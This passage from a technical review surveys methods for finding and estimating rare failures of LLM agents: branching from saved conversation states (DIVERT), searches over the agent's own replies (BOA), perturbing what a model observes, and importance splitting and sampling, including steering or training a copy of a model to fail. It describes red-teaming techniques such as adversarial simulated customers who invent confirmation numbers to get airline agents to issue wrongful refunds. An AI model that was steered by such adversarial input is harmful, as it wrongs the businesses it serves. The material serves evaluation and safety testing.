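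Signals from later in the run do better, but they are less useful for choosing a step. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) trained a classifier on 14 measures of uncertainty, summarised over completed runs, and detected failed runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. A tester could use this to decide which transcripts to read first. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) defines a measure that adds up the expected disagreement between two independent runs from the same state, giving later steps less weight. This accounts for where an action leads, but two runs can disagree at every step and both end correctly.

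Using a model's judgement of passing runs to choose where to branch remains largely untested. Shen and colleagues asked their judges about ten successful runs but did not start continuations from the steps that the judges flagged. Those steps may have been false alarms or real dangers that the agent happened to avoid. Running eight to sixteen continuations from each step would have begun to distinguish the two, at least for common failures. The junction chooser in Nakash and colleagues' branching method is closer to what a tester needs, because it looks for customer turns where a different message would change the agent's behaviour.

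A learned predictor would estimate $q(h)$ from the text of a prefix. Continuations can serve as training data, since each one begins with a known prefix and ends in a pass or a failure. Shen and colleagues suggest using their curves to build and rank such predictors. But the main agent's 15,576 continuations come from only 18 issues, so a predictor might learn the peculiarities of those issues. There is even less data on rare failures, because few runs contain one.

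A prefix with a high $q(h)$ isn't necessarily a decision point, so the tester could sample several possible next messages, predict the failure probability after each, and branch where the predictions differ most. For discovery, the predictor only has to rank prefixes well enough to send continuations to the right ones. An accurate $q(h)$ would be even more valuable for estimating rare failure rates, because it is the ideal guide to which runs to split.

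## What does branching find that full runs miss?

Restarting a saved conversation with the same agent and simulated user mostly produces continuations like those from full runs, but with less effort. To find something new, testers change the user's next message, search through replies the agent could have given, or alter the information the agent receives.

### Changing the customer's message

DIVERT (Diversity-Induced Evaluation via Branching of Trajectories) is the IBM Research method used in the insurance case. Nakash and colleagues first run each scenario in full a few times, and the test program saves the complete state just before every customer message.

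A saved state contains the conversation with its tool calls and results, the agent's memory and working notes, the simulated user's state, the task specification and the tools' database. It also contains who speaks next, the number of steps and errors so far, and the random seed. If any of this were missing, a continuation could differ because the saved state was incomplete. For example, if two continuations shared one database and the agent cancelled a reservation in the first, the second would begin with the reservation already cancelled. If the step count were reset, the steps before and after the save could total more than the 100 that a full run is allowed.

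Shen and colleagues rebuilt states by repeating commands and lost about a quarter of their runs to mismatches. Storing a copy of the state avoids these mismatches. Testers can do this in τ-bench because its database is an object inside the test program, but they can't copy a live website this way.

Reusing the stored seed helps show the effect of a changed message, because fewer other things vary. But a tester who wants to estimate $q(h)$ should use a new seed for each continuation, since the old seed could reproduce much of the same conversation.

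To make a branch, the program takes the existing runs in turn, whether they passed or failed. A language model reads the transcript and the customer's instructions, then picks the customer message whose replacement would most change the agent's behaviour without changing the customer's goal, and explains why. A model then uses that explanation to write three possible replacements, with a prompt that asks for messages that challenge the agent.

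The program converts each message $u$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(u)$, that represents its meaning. It compares each replacement $u_k$ with the original message $u$ and keeps the least similar one:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u_k} \frac{\phi(u_k)\cdot\phi(u)}{\|\phi(u_k)\|\,\|\phi(u)\|}$$

This fraction, the cosine similarity, is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The program then restores the state from just before the original message, inserts the replacement, and lets the agent and simulated user continue to the end. It adds the finished branch to the other runs, so later branches can start from it.

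Model judges were poor at locating the decisive step in coding runs, so the chosen message may not be the one that matters most. But a bad choice wastes only one continuation, and the message is chosen again for the next branch.

### The invented confirmation number

The insurance scenario tests whether the agent refuses to cancel when a customer lies about having insurance. The false claim was rare in the invented airline example, but here the simulated user has instructions to say she bought insurance. In the original run, where the agent escalated to a human, she had no policy number to hand and offered only a receipt for $300 of travel insurance.

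The model chose the message about the receipt. It reasoned that if the customer gave a confirmation number at this point, the agent might skip verification and process the refund. In the replacement message, the customer gave an invented number and claimed that the receipt linked the insurance to the reservation. The agent accepted this, asked the customer to confirm, and cancelled the reservation.

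When a simulated customer invents details, a recorded failure can be an artefact of the simulation. This failure looks genuine because the scenario calls for a lying customer, a real liar could also make up a number, and the record still showed no insurance.

Full runs might also have found this failure, because the ordinary simulated user could eventually have invented a number too. If it rarely did so, branching would still find the failure in far fewer attempts, as with the false claim in the airline example.

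### Results at equal numbers of runs

Nakash and colleagues tested DIVERT on 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom scenarios from the τ-bench collection. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B played the customer and wrote the replacement messages. The table compares six full runs of each scenario with two full runs plus four branches.

| Agent | Domain | Scenarios with a failure: 6 full runs | 2 full runs + 4 branches | Failed runs per 100,000 agent tokens: 6 full runs | 2 full runs + 4 branches |
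|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Airline | 40 | 43 | 15.2 | 18.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Retail | 82 | 90 | 13.9 | 18.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Telecom | 90 | 93 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Airline | 33 | 38 | 13.1 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Retail | 70 | 82 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Telecom | 81 | 88 | 21.0 | 29.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Airline | 42 | 40 | 92 | 177 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Retail | 108 | 108 | 91 | 155 |
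| Llama 4 Maverick | Telecom | 107 | 106 | 185 | 225 |

A difference of three airline scenarios could be due to chance, and the comparison has no margins of error. But with the first two agents, branching exposed failures in more scenarios than full runs did in all three domains, by as many as 12.

Branching found no additional failing scenarios with Llama 4 Maverick. In retail and telecom, few were left to find, because the model had already failed 102 of 114 retail scenarios and 99 of 114 telecom scenarios in a single full run of each. This explains the airline result less well. Llama 4 Maverick failed 35 of the 50 airline scenarios in a single run, but GPT-OSS-120B failed almost as many (32), and branching still found more failing scenarios with GPT-OSS-120B.

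The Llama results also show that failures per token can rise without any new scenario failing. If the agent makes an irreversible mistake before the branch, every continuation adds another failed run. Even when the branch comes before the mistake, continuations are correlated because they share a prefix. The number of failing scenarios is therefore the better measure of coverage, although it counts a scenario only once even if it contains several different failures.

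Full runs soon stopped exposing failures in new scenarios. With GPT-OSS-120B as the airline agent, ten full runs found failures in 42 scenarios, compared with 43 for one full run with ten branches and 46 for ten of each. The settings may have favoured branching. Nakash and colleagues ran the agent at temperature 0 and the simulated user at 0.7, so the deliberate randomness in the full runs came from the simulated user. Repeated full runs might have found failures in more scenarios at a higher agent temperature.

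The researchers also tried GPT-OSS-120B as the airline agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the customer, to test whether the benefit depended on using one model in both roles. Branching performed better again, but the reported scenario counts match those for the reverse pairing in all nine rows. That suggests a copying error, so this check adds little evidence.

All these agents fail often, and some recorded failures may come from known errors in the airline scenarios. The results show that branching can find more scenarios with common failures. Whether it would find a rare failure, such as one that occurs in 0.2% of runs, remains untested.

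### What the reused beginning contributes

Nakash and colleagues used an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a method, to separate the effect of reusing the beginnings of runs from the effect of changing messages. They gave each variant 12 runs per scenario, with GPT-OSS-120B as the agent, and averaged the results over the three domains.

| Variant | Failed runs per 100,000 agent tokens | Scenarios with a failure |
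|---|---|---|
| 12 full runs | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full runs + 4 branches, usual simulated user | 15.1 | 75 |
| The same, with a newly written customer message | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, keeping the least similar of three messages | 16.2 | 81 |

Reusing the beginning of a run saves tokens and accounts for 1.5 of the 2.6-point gain in failures found per 100,000 tokens, but it reduces coverage by three scenarios. Writing a new customer message then adds five scenarios. Choosing the least similar message adds only one more, which could be due to chance.

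The selection step produces more varied conversations. Among 4,500 replacement messages, the least similar in each group of three averaged 0.71 in similarity to the original, compared with 0.77 and 0.82 for the other two. The order was the same when the researchers continued the conversation from 1,200 of these messages and compared the rest of each conversation with the original. However, more varied conversations are not necessarily more likely to fail.

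The ablation omits two comparisons that would help explain the gain. The first is 12 full runs with a customer who tries to challenge the agent from the start. Some of DIVERT's extra coverage may come from a harder customer rather than from branching, since strategic customers in the earlier red-teaming study exposed many more violations without any saved states. The second is branching at a random customer message, which would show whether the model's choice of message matters.

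DIVERT modestly reduced token use in the airline runs, by a net average of 930 tokens, or 16% of a full run. An average full run used 4,069 agent tokens and 1,695 simulated-user tokens. DIVERT lowered these by 796 and 564, but used 103 tokens to choose the message and 326 to write three replacements.

The true saving is probably smaller, because 103 tokens can hardly include the transcript that the model has to read before choosing. Reading it may still be cheap if a small model does it. Nakash and colleagues estimate that choosing and writing messages costs at most 0.2% of what an expensive agent costs, but they use the same token counts.

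### Do the changed messages still fit the scenario?

A run passes the success check only if it ends with one particular final database. If a new message changes what the customer wants, an agent can serve the customer correctly and still fail the check. For example, a customer who was supposed to ask for a cancellation might ask to move the flight instead.

Nakash and colleagues therefore had GPT-OSS-120B judge whether the original and replacement messages still served the scenario's purpose. They did this only for the airline scenarios, the only ones with a written purpose. The model judged that 207 of the original messages (28.12%) missed the purpose, compared with 186 of the replacements (25.27%).

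The researchers conclude that branching slightly improves alignment with the purpose. But the percentages imply about 736 messages of each kind, and with samples of that size, a three-point difference could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that the replacements were not noticeably worse than the originals.

A miss rate of about one in four is high for both, but it may overstate the problem. The judge saw each message without the rest of the conversation, and a customer who only gives her user ID can be pursuing the right goal without showing it. The judge was also the same model that wrote the messages, so it could make the same mistakes. The researchers checked a sample of its decisions by hand and found them consistent.

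The check counts messages rather than failures, so it doesn't show how many of the newly failing scenarios came from a message that had drifted from the purpose. If drifting messages were more likely to lead to failures on the fixed database check, they would be overrepresented among the new failures. A tester should first read the transcripts of the new failures and discard any in which the agent did what the customer asked and the policy allowed.

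Even when a replacement message fits the scenario, it changes the distribution the test samples from. DIVERT prompts for challenging replacements and picks the one least like the message the simulated user sent. The share of branches that fail therefore does not estimate the overall failure rate $p$.

### Testing without saved states

Many testers can send messages to an agent but cannot copy its database or memory. In *AdaT²*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents from a successor to τ-bench using only two operations, starting a new session and sending a message. They first held exploratory conversations and had a language model extract statements about the policy from the agent's replies. Agents often reveal their rules when they refuse a request.

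Another model then turned each statement into a short scripted test, and an instruction such as "omit one required input" could change whether the test met the rule's condition. In a banking example, the agent may raise a card limit only after the customer correctly gives two of four personal details. One test supplies two details and another only one, so the agent should behave differently in each.

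The researchers planted eight policy faults in the airline agent and eight in the retail agent. Their tests detected all eight in the airline agent and four in the retail agent. An earlier method, AgentEval, detected five and two, but it used fewer than a third as many tests, so the gain is partly due to more testing. This approach reruns the beginnings that tests share, and a script fixed in advance cannot respond to what the agent says. But a tester can use it to vary customer messages systematically without saved states.

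### Searching the agent's own replies

Once the airline customer has made the false claim, the agent refuses a refund 90% of the time and wrongly grants one the other 10%. A tester could find the wrongful refund by sampling replies until one appears. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents BOA, a method that instead searches the agent's possible outputs using the probabilities the model assigns to each token. BOA needs access to those probabilities, and the researchers tested it on models they ran themselves.

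There are far too many possible outputs to check them all, so the tester sets a likelihood budget, $\varepsilon$, to exclude very improbable ones. Let $P(r)$ be the probability of a run $r$, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens the agent generates. Tool results count as fixed once the agent has made a call. A single cut-off for $P(r)$ would exclude nearly all long runs, because every additional token makes a run less probable. BOA therefore compares each run with others of at least the same length:

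$$P(r) \ge \varepsilon L_n, \qquad L_n = E\big[P(r_{1:n})\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in $r$, and $L_n$ is the average probability of the first $n$ tokens across runs that are at least that long. The safety score is the share of the remaining probability that belongs to safe runs:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{\text{safe runs in budget}} P(r)}{\sum_{\text{all runs in budget}} P(r)}$$

The customer-service agent in *The Token Not Taken* denies the request 2% of the time. If each of its four actions were a single token, $L_1$ would be $0.64^2+0.20^2+0.14^2+0.02^2 = 0.47$. If the denial is the only unsafe action, the score is 1 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, because the cut-off is 4.7% and the denial is out of budget. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the cut-off is 0.47%, so the denial counts and the score is 0.98.

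A score of 1 therefore rules out only unsafe runs above the cut-off, and only if the search has covered all of them. The choice of $\varepsilon$ matters a great deal, but the paper's experimental settings do not include its value.

The cut-off also becomes stricter in longer runs, because a few unusually probable runs dominate the average $L_n$. If the customer-service agent made 20 independent choices with these probabilities, a typical run would be about 60 times less probable than $L_{20}$, so it would be out of budget with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Real models are usually more certain of each token, which slows this effect but does not remove it. A similar problem occurs when one action can be worded in many ways, since a wrong refund could be fairly likely overall while each wording of it is below the cut-off.

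BOA takes its probabilities from the decoder that people will use, including limits such as top-p. With top-p set to 0.9, the decoder keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a total probability of 90%. The denial would then be impossible, and BOA would correctly exclude it.

### Chunks and turns

BOA builds a tree of possible replies in chunks of four tokens, with up to ten alternatives at each point. Judging after every token would use up the available time before the agent finished a single tool call. To score an unfinished reply, BOA generates five short continuations, and a judge model rates how safe they are. BOA first explores different openings, then concentrates on branches with low safety scores.

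After the agent finishes its turn, BOA samples several complete replies, carries out any tool calls, and starts a new tree from each result. A dangerous action may need several turns, for instance when the agent must look up an account before transferring money from it. BOA counts an invalid tool call as safe because the call has no effect. It stores earlier judgements and processes many branches together to save time.

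Scores then move up the tree, where each fork's score is the average of its branches' scores, weighted by their probabilities. This is the rule that links $q(h)$ to the values one step later, except that it leaves out branches below the likelihood budget.

BOA searches the agent's replies, so it could find the wrong refund after a false insurance claim, but only if the test already contains that claim. DIVERT could produce the claim, but it follows only one agent reply to each new message, so it could miss the wrong refund.

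### How much do BOA's scores show?

Lin, Suri and colleagues tested four open models, two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5, on 72 prompts from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of safety tests for agents. They first ran every model once with greedy decoding (temperature 0). They then selected some prompts that all four models handled safely, some that all four handled unsafely, and some with mixed results. They describe using six prompts in each of eight risk categories, but that totals 48, so the exact mix behind the averages is unclear.

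Llama 3.1 70B had an average BOA score of 0.88 on the prompts where greedy decoding had been safe for every model. Even on these prompts, the search found unsafe behaviour that did not appear in the single greedy run. Across all prompts, Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.53 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.52.

It is unclear what these numbers measure. The score is defined with each run weighted by its probability, but in the description of the experiments it is described as the fraction of explored runs that the judge labels safe. The two can differ widely because the search deliberately explores dangerous branches. After the false insurance claim, for example, a search might explore 5 refusals and 15 differently worded refunds. Then 25% of the explored runs would be safe, although the agent refuses 90% of the time.

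The 0.88 suggests an average chance of unsafe behaviour of about 12% within the budget if it is probability-weighted, but it doesn't estimate a probability if it is a plain fraction. Either way, an unsafe run that BOA finds is useful for discovery if the judge labelled it correctly. A search that favours low scores will also favour replies that the judge wrongly labels unsafe, so people should check the transcripts.

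The experiments also don't show that BOA beats ordinary sampling. The reported baseline is one greedy run per prompt, which cannot reveal a less likely reply, however dangerous. Lin, Suri and colleagues estimate that for most of the models, BOA used about as many tokens as 10 to 20 sampled runs. If an agent had a 12% chance of behaving unsafely on a prompt, 10 sampled runs would have a 72% chance of catching the behavior at least once, and 20 would have a 92% chance.

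A fair test would give random sampling the same number of tokens or the same computing time as BOA. It would be most informative to test rarer behaviour, where BOA could have a clear advantage, since 20 random runs have only a 4% chance of including a failure that occurs in 0.2% of runs.

The cost varied widely between models. BOA had up to 600 seconds per prompt on Nvidia H100 processors.

| Model | Generated tokens per prompt | Time per prompt |
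|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92,900 | 358 seconds |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6,700 | 122 seconds |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12,800 | 139 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,100 | 190 seconds |

At these speeds, 72 prompts take between about two and a half and seven hours. The smallest model used so many tokens because it kept making invalid tool calls and retrying. The largest model's figure of 1,100 tokens is surprisingly low, since five continuations of 100 tokens at each point would reach it after about two points. Either the count excludes those continuations or the search for this model was very small.

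### Changing what the agent observes

Adaptive stress testing is an older form of guided search, used for systems such as aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes it as a way to find the most likely path to a failure. A search program chooses disturbances in a simulator, measures how close the system comes to failing, and uses the results to choose the next disturbances. One version controls only the simulator's random number generator, so it doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state.

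The standard reward favours paths that end in failure and consist of likely events. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) also describes a miss distance, a measure of how close a run came to failing. This gives the search something to improve before it has found any failure. A customer-service test has no obvious equivalent, because a polite refusal after a false claim looks the same whether or not the agent nearly gave in. The probability that the model assigned to the refund might serve as a miss distance.

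Finding the most likely failure helps a developer decide what to repair, but its probability is only a lower bound on the overall failure rate, and often a very low one. The overall rate adds up the probabilities of every path that ends in failure. A related method compares two versions of a system to find failures that occur in only one of them, which would suit a developer who has just updated an agent.

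In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) adapted the approach to language models that make driving decisions. They froze a simulated highway at one moment and changed only the description the model received, as if a sensor had failed. The model then chose whether to change lanes, accelerate, slow down or do nothing.

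The search program could remove any of the position, speed, acceleration and lane data as long as at least one kind remained, which gives 15 combinations. It could also add noise, shuffle the details, remove the worked examples, and choose either a cautious or an aggressive driving instruction. Each of these four settings has two options, so there are $15 \times 2^4 = 240$ possible descriptions of each moment.

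The program arranged these changes as a tree and explored it with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries branches that have scored well more often while still trying others. At each new description, Chakraborty and colleagues asked the model for five decisions. They tried three measures of how undesirable the decisions were. Two were based on disagreement among the five, and the third used the simulator's penalties for bad driving, such as crashes. The reward for each change was the resulting increase in undesirability.

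When the search covered most of the tree and used one of the disagreement measures, Llama 3.2 3B gave more than two different decisions for 60% of the descriptions visited, compared with 52% for Dolphin 3.0 8B and 24% for Qwen 3 8B. Some disagreement is reasonable when the model no longer has the other cars' positions, and two different decisions can both be safe.

Searches limited to about 60 of the 240 descriptions found that 43% to 45% were unstable on average across the models, compared with 45% in the large search. The researchers take this as evidence that a small search characterises a model well. It does give a similar overall picture, but a random quarter of the descriptions would contain the same share on average. The figures therefore don't show that the small searches concentrated on unstable descriptions, as a guided search for failures should.

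Unlike the standard reward, this one also leaves out how likely each disturbance is. Losing the position data counts the same as losing the acceleration data, even if one sensor fails far more often. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a tester could add a penalty for unlikely failures.

For the airline agent, the equivalent disturbance is a lookup that omits the insurance field. The tester could restore the state just before the lookup, remove the field from the result, and run the conversation to its end. The driving test stops after one decision, but a customer-service agent misled by an incomplete record may still recover by checking again before it issues the refund.

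## How can runs aimed at failures still give a correct failure rate?

A tester who concentrates runs on a dangerous state can still estimate the overall failure rate correctly by dividing each failure's weight by the factor by which the method made it more common. Two methods much older than language models can make failures more common in this way. Importance splitting copies runs partway through, and importance sampling runs a changed version of the agent.

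### Copying runs and dividing their weight

Importance splitting treats a rare failure as a series of steps, each more likely than the failure itself. In the airline example, the customer makes a false insurance claim in 2% of runs, and the agent then gives a wrong refund in 10% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives the failure rate of 0.2%.

The tester starts 1,000 runs and saves the state of each just after the customer gives a reason. About 20 of these openings contain the false claim. The tester runs ten continuations from each of the 20, with new random seeds and everything else unchanged, and gives each continuation a weight of 1/10. The other 980 openings get one continuation each, with a weight of 1, because they could also fail. Of the 200 continuations after a false claim, about 20 end in a wrong refund. Their weights add up to 2, so the estimated rate is 2 out of 1,000 openings,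 or 0.2%.

In general, let opening $i$ have prefix $h_i$ and $m_i$ continuations, and let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if continuation $j$ fails and 0 if it passes. With $n$ openings, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} Y_{ij}$$

The inner average has an expected value of $q(h_i)$, and the average of $q$ over random openings is $p$. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeats of the whole test would equal the true rate. This holds however the tester chooses $m_i$, as long as the choice depends only on what happened up to the prefix and every opening gets at least one continuation. Adding continuations because the first few failed can introduce bias. DIVERT's branches can't give a failure rate this way, because DIVERT changes the customer's message as well as the number of runs.

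With 1,000 ordinary runs, the standard error would be 0.14 percentage points, or 71% of the true rate. The 180 extra continuations reduce it to 0.06 points, a level of precision that would otherwise take about 5,300 full runs. Because the number of openings with a false claim is random, even unlimited continuations would make the test only as precise as about 10,200 full runs.

The tester can do better by also splitting earlier, stopping 1,000 runs just before the customer gives a reason and generating ten reasons for each, with a weight of 1/10 per reason. About 200 of the 10,000 reasons will be false claims. If the tester runs ten continuations from each false claim, each continuation has a weight of 1/100, and the weights of the 200 or so wrong refunds again add up to about 2. Finishing the other 9,800 conversations would take a lot of compute, so the tester can keep a random tenth of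 them and multiply their weights by ten.

Splitting saves more samples as failures become rarer. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probability of 1 in 100,000, which can be divided into five steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. With 20,000 samples per step, splitting takes about 100,000 samples, while plain sampling needs about 10 million to reach a 10% error.

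Two recent methods apply the idea to text. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) gives more continuations to partial responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event, without training a model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits according to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. This method returned fewer estimates of exactly zero than other methods, and its estimates were often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally.

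### The ideal guide and the cost of a bad one

To decide which runs to copy, a tester needs a guide, which is a score for how close each prefix is to failure. The ideal guide is the prefix failure probability, $q(h)$. If every prefix copied at a given stage has the same $q(h)$, then which of them the test happens to reach adds no error. If the tester instead copies every run in which the customer mentions insurance, and nine in ten of those customers are telling the truth, then nine-tenths of the extra continuations start from conversations that cannot end in a wrong refund.

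But at the start of a run, $q(h)$ is the overall failure rate itself. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that computing the ideal guide therefore includes solving the original problem. An exact calculation would have to cover the whole tree of continuations, and a predictor trained on completed runs would have very few failures to learn from. Researchers measuring the curves for coding agents avoided this problem only because they started from runs that had already failed, and each curve took hundreds of continuations.

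Testers therefore have to use an imperfect guide. With correct weights the estimate remains unbiased, but a bad guide can make it much less precise than plain sampling. Suppose a tester thinks angry customers are more likely to lead to wrong refunds. The tester runs ten continuations from each angry opening, keeps only a random tenth of the calm openings, and multiplies the weights of those calm openings by ten. If all the false claims come from calm customers, 1,000 openings will produce 0.2 wrong refunds on average, each with a weight of 10. The average estimate is still 0.2%, but 82% of such tests will give an estimate of zero and most of the others will give 1%. With 1,000 ordinary runs, the chance of seeing no wrong refund would be only 14%.

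Yang and colleagues saw a similar problem in an experiment that repeatedly copied high-scoring partial outputs and dropped low-scoring ones. They scored each partial output using 20 look-aheads of two tokens. On ten events with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion, the method was on average 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling. The copies shared a few high-scoring beginnings, so the test explored fewer ways the event could happen.

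### Running a changed agent

Importance sampling makes failures more common from the start of the run. The tester changes the agent, the simulated user or both, and then corrects for the change. Let $P(r)$ be the probability of run $r$ in the original system and $P'(r)$ its probability in the changed one, and let $F(r)$ be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. Multiplying and dividing by $P'(r)$ gives

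$$p = \sum_r P(r)\,F(r) = \sum_r P'(r)\,\frac{P(r)}{P'(r)}\,F(r)$$

The right-hand side is an average over runs of the changed system, in which each failure has weight $w(r) = P(r)/P'(r)$. So the tester runs the changed system $N$ times, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by $N$. The result is unbiased if the changed system can produce every failing run that the original can.

Suppose that the changed simulated user makes the false insurance claim in 20% of runs instead of 2%, and the changed agent gives in 50% of the time instead of 10%. Each wrong refund then has the weight

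$$w = \frac{0.02}{0.20} \times \frac{0.10}{0.50} = 0.02$$

A thousand runs produce about 100 wrong refunds, whose weights add up to 2, so the estimated failure rate is again 0.2%. This estimate is as precise as one from about 55,000 ordinary runs.

The best possible change would multiply the probability of each next step $x$ by $q(hx)/q(h)$. The customer would then always make the false claim, and the agent would always give in. Every run would fail and have a weight of 0.002, so a single run would give the correct failure rate. But the tester would need to know $q(h)$ everywhere to make this change, including at the start, where it is the failure rate being estimated.

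### Unstable weights

The weight of a run is a product with one factor per token:

$$w(r) = \prod_t \frac{P(x_t \mid h_t)}{P'(x_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $x_t$ is token $t$ and $h_t$ is everything before it. Suppose the original model always chooses between two equally likely tokens, while the changed model prefers one of them by 55% to 45%. Each factor is then either 0.91 or 1.11. The table shows what happens if the choices are independent of each other and of whether the run fails. The last row uses the average number of agent tokens in DIVERT's airline runs.

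| Tokens | Typical weight | Runs needed, compared with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.78 | 1.7 times as many |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 23,000 times as many |
| 4,069 | 0.000000001 | $6 \times 10^{17}$ times as many |

The expected weight is 1 in every row, but at 1,000 tokens most of that average comes from a few extremely rare runs with enormous weights. A test of normal size will probably contain none of them, so its estimated failure rate will usually be far too low. The problem is smaller with real models, which give many tokens a probability close to 1. But even if only one token in ten behaved like those in the table, a test with runs of 4,069 tokens would need about 60 times as many runs.

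Only the weights of failing runs affect the estimate, and it doesn't matter if they are all small, as long as they are similar. Yang and colleagues show this by splitting the variance into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right]$$

In this formula, $r$ is the share of the changed system's runs that fail, and $D$ is the variance of the weights among failing runs divided by the square of their average. A good change raises $r$ and keeps $D$ small. Changing the agent only at the few decision points that matter helps keep $D$ small, because every token drawn from the original probabilities multiplies the run's weight by exactly 1.

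The observed weights can look similar even when the estimate is badly wrong. Suppose the airline agent issues wrong refunds in two ways, each in 0.1% of runs: it accepts an invented confirmation number, or it refunds the customer as a goodwill gesture. The changed system makes the first failure 100 times as common and the second 100 times rarer. In a test of 1,000 runs, the tester will see about 100 failures of the first kind, each with a weight of 0.01, and report a rate of 0.1% with a narrow margin of error. In about one test out of 100, a goodwill refund will appear with a weight of 100, and the estimate will jump to about 10%. The average over all tests is the correct 0.2%, but about 99% of them give half that rate, with no sign that they missed the second kind of failure.

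The tester can partly fix this by taking half of the runs from the original system and calculating the weights for the mixture. No weight can then exceed 2, so a single run can't add ten percentage points to the estimate. But the chance that at least one of 500 original runs includes a goodwill refund is only about 40%, so the tester can still miss it.

### Training or steering a model to fail

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create the changed model by activation steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it writes. They look for a version that is similar to the original but more likely to give harmful answers, then weight its answers to estimate how often the original would give harmful ones. According to Yang and colleagues, this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for harmful answers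 with probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

Because the method is a form of importance sampling, its estimate is unbiased if the steered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. It estimates the rate of answers that a judge labels harmful, so the judge's errors affect the result. The tester also needs examples of the harmful behaviour to find the steering direction, and some actual harmful outputs to set the steering strength. These requirements seriously limit the method when nobody has yet seen the failure.

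Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event without needing examples of it. In each of 300 training steps, they draw 128 outputs from the current copy and adjust a small set of added parameters to raise a surrogate, a score that can guide training before the event has occurred. A penalty limits how far the copy's token probabilities move from the original's, and it grows stronger when the importance weights become too uneven. After training, the researchers freeze the copy, draw new outputs and compute their exact importance weights, so the final estimate is unbiased under the usual condition.

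The surrogate should be high for every kind of failure, but it doesn't have to define the failure. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting data, the surrogate could be the probability of a delete command. For the airline agent, it could be the probability of the tool call that issues a refund. Training would also produce many legitimate refunds, but the success check would discard them. A surrogate based on confirmation numbers would be worse because it would not cover the goodwill refunds, and the penalty could not restore them.

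The experiments covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events were the appearance of one particular token in an output of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Others required three particular tokens, or text that a simple classifier rated as profane. The rarest event had a probability of about one in a billion.

The researchers could check the single-token estimates against reference values computed from ordinary outputs. At every position in an output, the model assigns a probability to the target token coming next. Adding these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, even from outputs that never contain the token. With about a million outputs for each model and length, the reference values for the rarest events had standard errors of about 1%.

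The researchers counted how many outputs each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference. The table gives results for GPT-2 Small with ten-token outputs. The last column shows the total computing time of plain sampling divided by that of Iterative Unalignment, including training.

| Event | Probability | Outputs, plain sampling | Outputs, trained copy | Gain including training |
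|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens in order | $2.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| Three tokens in order | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| Three tokens in order | $5.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| Three tokens in order | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |
| One token (average of ten events) | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 |

For single-token events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the average gain on GPT-2 Small was above 800 at all three lengths, with training included. This is strong evidence that importance sampling can work for very rare events in short text, but the estimates are coarse. With 128 outputs after training, the average 95th-percentile error for events below $10^{-7}$ was a factor of about 15.

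For more common events, training takes more computing than it saves. For an event with probability $2.6 \times 10^{-3}$, close to the airline example's failure rate, Iterative Unalignment took about 59 times as much computing as plain sampling. Training alone uses 38,400 outputs, and the same number of ordinary airline runs would contain about 77 wrong refunds.

The targets were also unusually convenient, because the surrogate for a single-token event was the average log-probability of that token. Gains were smaller when the event required three tokens, and smallest when those tokens could appear in any order. In that case the best gain, including training, was 11. A wrong refund may be an even harder target, because it can happen through many conversations.

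Yang and colleagues also tested a method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026). It cuts an output at a random point, generates a new ending, and uses a score to decide whether to keep the new version. Its estimates were good for the two events with probabilities above one in 100,000, but it never found any of the three events with probabilities below two in a million. The comparison covered only five events, and Yang and colleagues did not tune the settings for each one, so the method might do better with tuning.

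### Extrapolating from a less safe model

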